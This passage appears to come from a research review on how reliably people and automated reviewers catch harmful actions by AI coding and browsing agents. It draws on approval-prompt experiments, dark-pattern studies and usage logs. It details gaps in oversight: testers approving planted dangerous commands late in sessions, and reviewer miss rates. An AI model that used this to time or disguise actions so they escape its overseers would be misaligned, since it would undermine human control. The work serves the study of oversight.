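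An instruction to supervise an agent is closer to a direct request for effort than to a faint hint, and direct requests changed effort a good deal. The extra effort should raise the catch rate most for errors that anyone who looked would recognise, and least for errors that people find only if they already suspect them, such as the ignored refunds.

Researchers could try to bound a catch rate by telling some participants that the researchers expect closer checking than usual, and telling others that they expect less. This method assumes that the message changes only what participants think the researchers want. But participants who are asked to check less could still infer that somebody cares about checking, and might look harder as a result. Both groups could then catch more than an ordinary user would, and the true rate would be below the range.

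### When the laboratory makes people less careful

Orne's participants did whatever the experimenter asked. In an agent study, researchers may ask participants to check the agent or to finish a task, and the request to finish a task can lead people to approve actions they would stop when using an agent at home.

Research on browser security warnings allows a comparison between laboratory and field. A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm a website's identity, which may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) brought 100 people into a laboratory and showed them one of five warning designs when they tried to look something up on their own bank's website. Of those who saw the Firefox 3 warning, 55% continued to the bank's website anyway, compared with 90% of those who saw the warnings from Firefox 2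 and Internet Explorer 7.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed telemetry on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users clicked through about a third of certificate warnings. Users of both browsers clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and about phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. These rates suggest that warnings are more useful than a reader might have concluded from the earlier study, which made them seem close to useless.

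The laboratory setting could explain part of the difference. The researchers had asked participants to get information from the bank, so a helpful participant would go ahead. People may also assume that a university will not let them come to harm. Users doing their own errands could close the page.

But some field figures were high. Chrome users clicked through 70% of certificate warnings, a higher rate than among the laboratory participants who saw the Firefox 3 design. Part of the gap between the browsers may be due to how they handled repeat visits. Firefox by default stored a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on later visits, so people who regularly used a badly configured site added to Chrome's count each time. The mix of websites also differed, and it is easier to abandon an unknown page found in a search than to give up on using one's bank's site.

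Neither study measured a catch rate as the term is used for agents. Most certificate warnings in everyday browsing come from legitimate sites with faulty settings, and telemetry does not record which warnings involved an attack. A user who leaves the page may also not have read the warning. Still, the comparison undermines the assumption that laboratory studies always overstate how careful people are. For example, a participant who has agreed to finish a coding job within an hour may approve a doubtful command because refusing it would delay the job.

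### Hiding the purpose, and finding out whether it stayed hidden

Researchers can remove some of these influences by writing neutral instructions, which describe the task without mentioning danger, error or supervision. Economists go further and remove all context, calling the choices A and B. *Experimental methods revisiting* (2026) traces this practice to the wish to avoid bias and demand effects from richer descriptions. Studies of checking can use only a little of this approach, because participants can't judge a command unless they know what it does, for example that it deletes a folder of reports.

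A cover task gives participants something else to do, such as fixing a program, while researchers record how they respond to prompts along the way. Participants are no longer instructed to check, but the researchers have to conceal the study's purpose and should explain it afterwards. A cover task also brings back the pressure to finish, which researchers can reduce by making clear that there is no penalty for stopping or leaving the task incomplete.

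Of the remedies, using realistic base rates takes the most participant time. To observe 100 unwanted actions at a rate of one in a thousand, researchers need 100,000 prompts, or about 220 hours of decisions at the eight seconds that Yan's participants took. If 1,000 people answered 100 prompts each, fewer than one in ten would see an unwanted action. Researchers could use fewer prompts by placing a single unwanted action late in each person's session, after many harmless ones. In a 100-prompt session, the rate would still be about 1%, higher than one in a thousand, but participants would have no earlier unwanted action to learn from.

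Some participants may work out what a study is testing, whatever its design, so researchers need to ask them whether they did. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) asked this in a study of dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked protection plan. The 29 participants shopped without an agent in a meeting room on a university campus. The researchers described the session as a simulated online shopping experiment and asked people to shop as naturally as they could, while a browser extension inserted dark patterns into the real websites.

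Before revealing the study's purpose, the interviewers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and why there had been so many pop-ups and offers. Of the 29 participants, 25 believed these came from the websites, and four (13.8%) suspected the researchers. One of the four had noticed that the pop-ups looked alike across sites, and thought that visiting a single website would have raised no suspicion. Every task included a planted pattern and each person did between 10 and 20 tasks, so the frequency of the planted content helped to reveal that it was planted.

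With 29 participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 31%. The reported figure may also be too low. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide what they guessed because they know it could spoil their data, and researchers would rather not hear it. He advised starting with an open question about the experiment's purpose, pressing anyone who answers "I don't know" for a guess, and leaving specific questions until much later. The interviewer should not know how the participant behaved. Guo and colleagues also started with a general question, but their second question drew attention to the pop-ups.

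Orne also suggested showing the materials to a separate group who never do the task and asking them what they think the researcher wants to prove. If most of them guess that the study is about whether people read the prompts, the researcher knows before collecting any data that the cover story has failed.

Researchers who know which participants were suspicious can compare that group's catch rate with everyone else's, but a higher rate would not show that suspicion caused it. Suspicious participants may be more observant, or may have become suspicious because they caught the planted action. Mummolo and Peterson avoided the second problem by grouping people by whether they had guessed the purpose of one experiment in a survey, then comparing the two groups' behaviour in the next experiment. The difference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A study of agents could do the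 same with two unrelated tasks, asking about the purpose of the first before the second begins, provided the question itself does not make participants suspicious.

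## What people catch when they do not know what is being measured

In uninstructed checking, people use an agent without being told that their checking is under study. Ordinary users always check this way. Researchers can imitate this by giving participants a job to finish and planting a bad action or a faulty result along the way. Such a study falls between instructed checking and real use. The researchers know which actions were bad, and participants have to realise for themselves that something needs judging. But the participants are still paid, work on somebody else's files, and know they are being recorded.

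These studies differ in how well they hide their purpose. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, each person encountered only one planted command, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. Two smaller studies asked participants about checking or manipulation after every task, so after the first task their participants had a hint of what was being measured.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

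Of the 1,053 testers who saw a permission prompt change to a plainly dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases the reviewer blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester refused a command that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases, and both allowed it in 110.

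| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance has little influence on the human catch rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%.

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less dangerous to both. Together, the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. This estimate holds only if people would behave the same way with a reviewer in place. Someone who saw only two or three prompts a day might read them more carefully than the testers did.

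Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's article doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate, so readers can't calculate their d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Claude Code's users approve 97% of all prompts. If the testers similarly refused 3% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with about 1.8 for the people who approved each action in Yan's simulated day.

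The study's design could have made 13.6% too high or too low as an estimate of what users catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than a developer working alone. But they thought it was a coding study, and a tester who thought the researchers were grading her code or her speed had a reason to keep approving the agent's actions.

The test environment probably lowered the catch rate. The machines existed only for the study, so a destructive command would do no real harm. A tester could have understood such a command and reasonably approved it, but the study would count that as a miss. This also makes the comparison with the reviewer a little unfair, since auto mode is meant to block destructive and irreversible actions whether or not anyone would regret them.

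Testers weren't working on their own projects, so they knew less about the files and had less reason to care about them. Their lack of knowledge probably mattered little, because anyone who can read shell commands should recognise a plainly dangerous one. Real dangers are often harder to see. For example, the shop developer's `rm -r reports_old` looks like routine cleanup to anyone who has forgotten the spreadsheet. Danger was therefore easier to spot in the experiment than in real use, so the catch rate may be too high.

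The way the command appeared may also have helped testers notice it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the command did not come from what the agent was doing. Someone following the work could have noticed that it did not fit. When a real agent deletes the wrong folder, the deletion is usually part of a plan that otherwise makes sense.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. The article calls them professional testers, while Anthropic's chart caption calls them paid developers. Testers with little command-line experience would catch less than people who use Claude Code every day.

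The study recorded only the decision at the prompt, so a tester who approved the command and then tried to stop the agent would still count as having missed it. This matters little for a command that takes effect immediately.

Anthropic published the result in an article explaining why auto mode would become the default, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure for people and a high one for its reviewer. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which gives some protection against misreporting but none against choosing a favourable test. The test may have favoured the reviewer, which is built to block plainly dangerous commands, and approving single commands may be the kind of checking people do worst. Even so, a modest bias could not produce a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic also still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes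 to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

The most serious of these doubts concerns the disposable environment. The experiment is good evidence that people with nothing to lose will approve almost anything during a long coding session, but weaker evidence that developers would do the same when their own files are at risk.

### Programmers who knew that the tests were incomplete

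The 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fell between uninstructed and instructed checking. They were asked to build small features with a coding agent, not to judge it. But they had read that the automatic checks did not guarantee correct code. After each task, they also rated how thoroughly they had examined the agent's suggestions, so by the second task they could guess that the researchers cared about this. They wore smart glasses that tracked their eye movements and a watch that took physiological measurements, so they knew they were being observed.

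All of this should have raised the catch rate, which was 28 of 71 silent defects (those the automatic checks did not reveal). On the other hand, one participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve the effort of a serious job.

Participants fixed more silent defects in the second round, after seeing their first results, even though they checked about as often. In both rounds, they went beyond the required checks in about 92% of the tasks with a silent defect, but they recognised the defect in 31% of these tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. They also seemed to aim their tests better, examining a risk connected to the requirements in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, although a rise of that size could be due to chance.

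Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code was correct and two in which it visibly failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining why. For example, the code might return an empty list instead of a list of class attendances. Participants had little trouble recognising these failures, and could not move on until the checks passed.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups did not get the same mix of tasks, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to undo the effect of a failure, and users of an agent that usually works would be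 less careful most of the time.

In the first round, participants were almost as confident when they had not fixed the silent defect (4.12 out of 5 on average) as when they had (4.30). After learning their results, they were not noticeably less confident in the second round, although several had handed in faulty code.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. The average rating was 4.14 for tasks in which participants fixed the defect and 3.49 for those in which they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they caught. But people used the scale differently, and one person's 4 could involve less checking than another's 3. A company that asked its users this question therefore could not use the answers to rank them by thoroughness.

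Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of the difference is the time they needed to repair the defects they found.

Time without typing was the clearest sign in the logs of whether participants fixed the silent defect. They spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed it, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. Participants may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, but keyboard records cannot confirm that. A researcher in a laboratory can at least see that the person is still at the desk, whereas a pause in a product's usage records could mean that the user has left.

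People with more programming skill had a higher catch rate, but people with more experience using agents did not, perhaps because delegating work teaches people how to get results from an agent but not how the code can go wrong. The less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others, so they could not tell from their own confidence that a task was beyond them.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

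People can also supervise an agent that somebody else is trying to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites modelled on popular shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data or a false claim that stock was running out. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a browser, on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

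The study simulated supervision by having participants watch recordings of Operator at work, next to a written account of its steps. They could pause the video when the agent would have asked for confirmation. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

Supervised tasks generally ended better than tasks people did alone. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 websites and less often on two. On the other four, everyone in both groups avoided it. Each comparison included about 11 people, so the results for individual websites are rough.

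These avoidance rates include many cases where the agent avoided the manipulation by itself, so they don't measure how often people caught it. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 websites, and a supervisor on those sites only had to let it continue. On the other five, it stopped and asked the user what to do, so the results for those five come closest to measuring how often people catch the manipulation.

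| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Based on the published percentages, people avoided the manipulation in about 18 of 55 attempts (33%) when acting alone and about 29 of 55 (53%) when supervising an agent.

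People did better when supervising an agent than when working alone, although they did not notice more of the manipulative designs. Asked whether they had noticed one, they answered "no" 66% of the time as supervisors and 59% of the time when working alone. Many supervisors had ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this protected them even when they had not spotted the manipulative design. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose and never saw the alternatives. Eight said they missed actions because they were switching between the video and the written account.

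Participants lost nothing by ending a task, whereas people who stop an agent at home still have their shopping to do, so the study may overstate how often people stop an agent for vague reasons. The personal data in the tasks was fictional, which may have had the opposite effect by giving participants less to protect. A larger problem is that the questionnaire asked about manipulative design after every task, so participants had good reason to look for it from the second website onwards. Giving each person only one website would have hidden the study's purpose better but required many more people.

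When Operator asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. Anthropic's testers also received explicit requests, but some had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one. People may examine a confirmation request that comes once or twice in a task, at the moment of payment, more carefully than a permission prompt for a shell command.

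People notice much less when neither the agent nor the researchers draw attention to the problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and asked only at the end whether anything had seemed unusual. In the group that saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of the answers were "yes" or "unsure". The rate was 25% in the group that an alert interrupted when the agent's output was suspicious. These figures measure whether people noticed something, not whether they refused it.

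### Why subtracting one rate from another does not work

The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the people who approved each action in Yan's simulated day refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones. We can't tell how much of this 46-point difference comes from telling people to supervise, because the studies also differ in almost everything else that affects a catch rate.

| Study | What participants knew about the purpose | How common faults were | Caught |
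|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session with a dangerous command | They were being evaluated, but not on what | One planted prompt per session | 14% |
| Python tasks, first round | The automatic checks were incomplete | One silent defect and one visible failure in three tasks | 28% |
| Python tasks, second round | As before, and they had seen their results | As before | 51% |
| Five manipulative websites where the agent asked | A questionnaire after each task asked about manipulation | One on every website | 53% |
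| Finished outputs of a web agent | Their task was to judge correctness | Half of the outputs | 54% |
| Simulated day, approving each action | Their job was to supervise an assistant | 39% of the actions | 60% |

The catch rate rises as participants know more about the study's purpose, as expected if instructions matter. But faults also become much more common after the first row, so the difference in base rates could explain the rise too. Two of the rates are nearly identical, although one comes from people who watched videos of an agent shopping and the other from people who spent minutes redoing a piece of research.

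According to signal detection theory, a difference in base rates alone could produce a larger gap than the one between the two studies. Suppose people have a d′ of 1.8, like those who approved each action in Yan's study, and consider a miss and a needless refusal equally bad. Their best policy would catch 74% of unwanted actions if 39% of all actions were unwanted, but only 10% if one action in 50 were. That is a difference of 64 percentage points with no change in instructions.

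Rarity still does not fully explain the testers' result, because the planted command was supposed to be obvious. Someone with a d′ of 3, who could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones far more reliably, should catch 58% of the dangerous ones when they make up one command in 50. The testers' low catch rate suggests that many did not read the prompt, or read it and did not care what happened to a test machine. Asking them afterwards what they had approved would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

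The prompts were also very different. Yan's were in plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount of money involved. For example, 22 of 34 people refused a prompt to permanently delete an old work timesheet. A shell command can be just as destructive without containing the word "delete", and it looks much like the harmless command before it to anyone who does not read shell commands fluently. But some of Yan's participants may have wanted the overreaching action, as with the phone call to the airport, whereas hardly anyone wants a plainly dangerous command. So the wording made Yan's task easier and the choice of actions made it harder, and nobody has measured the size of either effect.

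The same is true of automated reviewers, even though nobody has to wonder whether they have guessed the purpose of a study. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands planted in the testers' sessions. On synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic figures for production traffic, a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The paper then tests auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Tests that plant a "clearly dangerous" command leave out these doubtful cases, where a person who knows the project could contribute most.

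To measure the effect of telling testers to look out for dangerous commands, researchers would have to plant the same command in the same kind of session and give that instruction to a random half of the testers. None of these studies did that. The closest substitute is the rise of 24 percentage points between the two rounds of Python tasks. The same people did both rounds, and the researchers randomised which set of tasks came first, but practice may account for part of the rise.

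## Whether higher stakes bring closer checking

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had nothing of their own on the machine. If people check more closely when their own files are at risk, ordinary developers may have a higher catch rate than the testers did.

Stakes are the lost work, lost money or blame that a missed error would bring the person doing the checking. If the agent deletes the spreadsheet of exchange rates, the shop developer may lose an afternoon entering the rates again. Her colleague also loses his or her corrections, and the shop may publish wrong sales figures, but harm to others is part of her stakes only so far as she cares about it or has to answer for it. Stakes also differ from dangers that exist only in a study's story, because a participant who plays a doctor with savings to protect receives the same fee whatever happens to the savings.

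### When a check is worth the time

A check always takes time, but it pays off only if the action is bad and the check reveals it. It is therefore worth making when

(chance the action is bad) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss) > (cost of the check).

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is bad and that a ten-second check catches half of the bad ones. If a bad action destroys two hours of work, or 7,200 seconds, the check saves 7,200 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 3.6 seconds on average, so a developer who only wants to save time has no reason to make it. If a bad action destroys a 40-hour week of work, the same check saves 72 seconds on average and is worth making. The check saves more time than it takes when the potential loss exceeds about five and a half hours of work.

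How much time a check is worth depends as much on its chance of catching the error as on the size of the loss. If a check catches only one bad action in 20, even the risk of losing a week justifies only 7.2 seconds of checking. Rereading `rm -r reports_old` is a similarly weak check for the shop developer. Higher stakes give her a reason to list the folder's files instead, but she still has to think of doing that.

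Under the model, the amount of checking worth doing also varies from prompt to prompt. If 20 of the 1,000 actions delete something, and there is an even chance that the one bad action is among them, each deletion has a 2.5% chance of being bad. With only two hours of work at risk, checking a deletion is worth up to 90 seconds, while checking any of the other 980 actions is worth less than two seconds. A developer who approves nearly everything at a glance but stops to check deletions could therefore be following the model exactly.

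The developer estimates all of these quantities herself. She doesn't know how often her agent goes wrong, and she may overrate her backups, which reduce the loss to the time needed to restore the files.

A laboratory changes both sides of the comparison. Participants usually lose nothing when they miss an error, so by this formula no check is worth making. In Yan's simulated day, where 39% of the actions overreached, a loss of one minute per missed overreach would have justified a ten-second check that caught half of them, but participants lost nothing. A participant paid by the hour also loses nothing by checking, though one on a flat fee can leave sooner by skipping the check. Participants probably check mostly out of conscientiousness and a wish to please the researcher. The formula leaves out both motives, so we can't use it to predict whether the same person would check more or less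 at work.

### Paying people to be right

Researchers can restore some of the missing stakes by paying for correct answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept wrong AI answers are often making the kind of choice the formula describes. To test this, they had 114 people solve difficult mazes with a simulated AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half.

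Half of the participants also saw an explanation highlighted on the maze, which made suggestions easier to check. In the researchers' statistical models, the explanation reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions by more than twice as much as multiplying the bonus by 50 did.

Bonuses for accuracy don't always help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and did not make people rely less on wrong assistance. It may have helped with difficult cases. Among the cases the AI got wrong, people working without assistance answered 67.1% correctly when they could earn a bonus and 61.4% when they could not, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Results were more encouraging in the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). With money at stake, people asked for AI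 advice less often and withheld judgement more often, and they gave more correct answers when advice was available.

Study participants who can earn a few cents for a correct answer may feel less is at stake than people who could lose a week's work. Researchers can't destroy participants' files to test this, but one team had people use their own bank accounts.

### Logging in to one's own bank account

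In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) invited 67 customers of one bank to a Harvard classroom building and asked them to look up details such as the date of the last statement. Twenty-eight logged in to their own accounts. Nineteen played a doctor with a test account, and another 20 played the same doctor but also read that he wanted to protect his password. Everyone received $25.

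Over three logins, the researchers made the connection look less and less safe, although it remained secure. First, the browser's lock icon and the "https" in the address bar disappeared. Next, a maintenance notice replaced the picture that customers had chosen to help them recognise the bank's real site. Finally, a full-page browser warning advised participants not to continue.

| Sign of danger | Own account: entered password | Role: entered password | Role with security reminder: entered password |
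|---|---|---|---|
| Lock icon and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |

The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

Schechter and colleagues counted how many signs of danger each participant ignored before stopping. Participants using their own accounts ignored significantly fewer than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037). The own-account group had no security reminder, so the fairest comparison is with the role players who also had none, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.184). At the warning page, 36% of the own-account group and 63% of all role players went ahead, but the samples are very small, so the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 50 percentage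 points.

Andrew Patrick argued on his blog, in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), that the study had lost some of its most cautious people, because three had refused to sign the consent form out of worry about their bank data and five others could not remember their passwords or security answers. He thought the classroom and the formal task sheets had pushed the rest to finish. He also objected that nobody had checked whether the participants felt at risk. A colleague of Dhamija's who had reviewed the paper replied that people who worry about researchers seeing their data don't necessarily watch for missing icons. In the reviewer's view, participants' failure to grasp the danger was what the study had set out to show.

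That is a good answer to whether the bank's security signs work, but it doesn't help much with the effect of stakes. A student who trusts Harvard with her password may see no risk to her account, so the study may be comparing two groups who both feel safe. If many participants felt that way, a danger they believed in could have a larger effect than Schechter and colleagues found.

Risking their own money did little to help participants notice missing security signs. All 27 ignored the absent lock icon, and 23 of 25 entered their passwords without seeing their picture. Most stopped only when a warning filled the screen, and by then the two missing signs may have added to their suspicions. The prompt for `rm -r reports_old` is more like the missing picture than the warning page, so the developer has to realise that something is wrong before her stake in the spreadsheet can lead her to refuse.

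### Where people say they look harder

People who use agents generally say they want to check the high-stakes steps. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Apple employees what looked like a browser agent but was really a researcher operating the mouse and keyboard from another room. Ten participants used it to book a holiday rental, which ended with a payment. The other ten used it to shop online, a task in which the agent opened a customer service chat.

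Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as buying something they could not cancel. One thought the agent was about to start a voice call and found this "a bit scary". One participant expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly the first few times, but to hesitate over larger purchases. Another didn't want to hear from the agent until it was about to press the final button.

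These wishes fit the model, which puts checks where the loss would be large. Participants also considered how likely an error was. One said that if he had never registered a bus card before, he would want to go through it step by step, even though little was at stake. Judging an agent by its first few payments is riskier, because an agent that gets a tenth of its payments wrong still has a 59% chance of getting the first five right.

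People who want an agent to ask them before it acts may not check properly when it does. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure whether participants would have spotted a wrong amount on the payment page. Most participants agreed that in real life they would be unlikely to follow the agent's every move, because using it would then save them little time. They were also talking to researchers from their own company, which may have made them sound more careful than they are.

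Developers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 70% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. But 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent ran in an isolated, controlled environment.

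Nearly a third (31%) were more careful at work than on personal projects, even though the files they could lose at home were their own. This suggests that answering to an employer can feel worse than losing one's own work.

People also report checking chatbots' answers more closely when the stakes are higher. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 39% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check answers. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described deciding whether to verify an answer based on the possible consequences of an error. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

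All of this is self-reported, and most people would like to think they take care when it matters. The chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?* valued accuracy but didn't verify answers consistently. Among the practitioners, 34% told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

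### Developers who know the risks

If stakes decide how closely people check, developers who work on dangerous systems should be the least likely to approve actions without looking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking about work on dangerous systems and about approving actions without looking. They recruited people in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the research panel Prolific, and offered US$6 for a valid response. They discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions they received, including 251 completed implausibly fast. The remaining respondents were volunteers from 25 countries, most living in the United States, and may not be typical of developers.

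Respondents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review during the past month or their last typical month of work. The researchers had no logs to compare with these answers. Respondents may also have differed in what they considered a close review.

Just over half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also check actions closely before approving them. But the 61% doesn't measure carelessness, because one type of action was enough to be counted, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action quickly.

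Two other results are harder to reconcile with the model. First, of the 147 respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The model suggests the opposite, since knowing of such problems should make a bad action seem more likely and a check more worthwhile.

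The second concerns the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. The model predicts closer checking only if developers expect to share the consequences of a failure. They may not, since a fault in hospital software hurts patients first and the developer may never hear about it. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether respondents expected to share the consequences.

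The differences between types of action seem closer to what the model predicts. Without close review, 21% of respondents often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files, while 36% often let one access the internet, outside services or connected tools.

The developers in the study by Salerno and colleagues compared their own behaviour in risky and ordinary situations, whereas Wu and colleagues compared different people. Both sets of answers can be true. For example, a hobbyist might get ten prompts a day and read 60% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the risky ones, while a hospital programmer might get 200 a day and read 10% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the risky ones. Both take more care when the risk is higher, but the programmer, whose job has higher stakes, reads a smaller share of both kinds of prompt.

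### Why the better informed might check less

Heavy use of agents could explain both results, since someone who works with agents all day hears about more incidents and has more prompts to answer. Wu and colleagues adjusted the comparison for how often and how long respondents had used agents and how they were recruited. After the adjustment, respondents who knew of an incident still had 2.8 times the odds of often approving without close review, down from 3.0. Heavier use measured this way therefore explains little of the difference. But half of all respondents used agents every day, and one daily user might answer five prompts while another answers several hundred.

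Developers who know the risks may also rely on other protection. A team that builds medical software probably has test systems, restricted accounts and a second reviewer, so approving a bad action may do less damage there than in a hobby project. The loss in the formula is then smaller, and skipping the check may be reasonable. The survey gives this explanation little support, since respondents who worried more about the risks were no more likely to use safeguards, and neither were those who gave their agents more autonomy. But Wu and colleagues did not report the same comparison for safety-critical work or ask which actions respondents had approved in advance. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request, and 57% of respondents said they watched its output and stepped in when needed.

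Time pressure can offset the effect of higher stakes. A developer with a deadline in an hour has less time to spare for checking than on a quiet afternoon, and important projects often have the tightest deadlines. Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The researchers did not measure workload, so they could not tell how much of the difference between the groups came from it.

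The order of events could be the reverse of what the model assumes, since a developer who approves everything is more likely to have an accident and therefore to know of an incident. Differences in how people answer surveys could also matter. Someone who has read about agents leaking passwords may have a stricter idea of what counts as a close review, so she might admit to skipping it more often than a less informed colleague who gives the prompts the same attention.

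## Why experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt more often

In February 2026, Anthropic compared new and experienced Claude Code users using usage records, which show what people actually did, whereas surveys rely on what developers remember. Experienced users let the agent work without any approval about twice as often as newcomers, but they also interrupted it nearly twice as often.

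### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions on their account used full auto-approval, where they approve nothing by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. These figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent exchange messages, and only accounts opened after 19 September 2025.

The most experienced users in this comparison are very heavy users. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, when the oldest of these accounts was five months old, and reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day. The comparison leaves out people who had used Claude Code for longer, and a programmer with 20 years of experience counts as a newcomer in her first week with it. Most accounts that reached 750 sessions did so late in the period, after the product had changed.

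Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Too few accounts had a very large number of sessions for Anthropic to tell whether the rate was levelling off.

Two further results seem to conflict with this pattern. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On the public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures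 are upper limits.

Neither result contradicts the rise in interruptions. The employees' figure is measured per session and tracked over calendar time, not by each person's experience. It probably also counts more than interruptions, because Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports about four turns in a typical session, too few for 5.4 interruptions unless employees' sessions were much longer. On the API, Anthropic cannot see how experienced a user is, and approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

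### Does approving less mean checking less?

Anyone who concludes from the auto-approval figures that experienced users check less is relying on four premises:

1. Experienced users leave more actions unapproved.
2. If nobody approves an action beforehand, nobody checks it beforehand.
3. Newcomers who approve actions by hand do check them.
4. Experienced users do not make up for the missing checks by watching the agent or inspecting its work later.

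The usage records show little more than that experienced users let more actions run without approving each one. An action that runs without a prompt usually gets no check beforehand, although the user may have reviewed the agent's plan.

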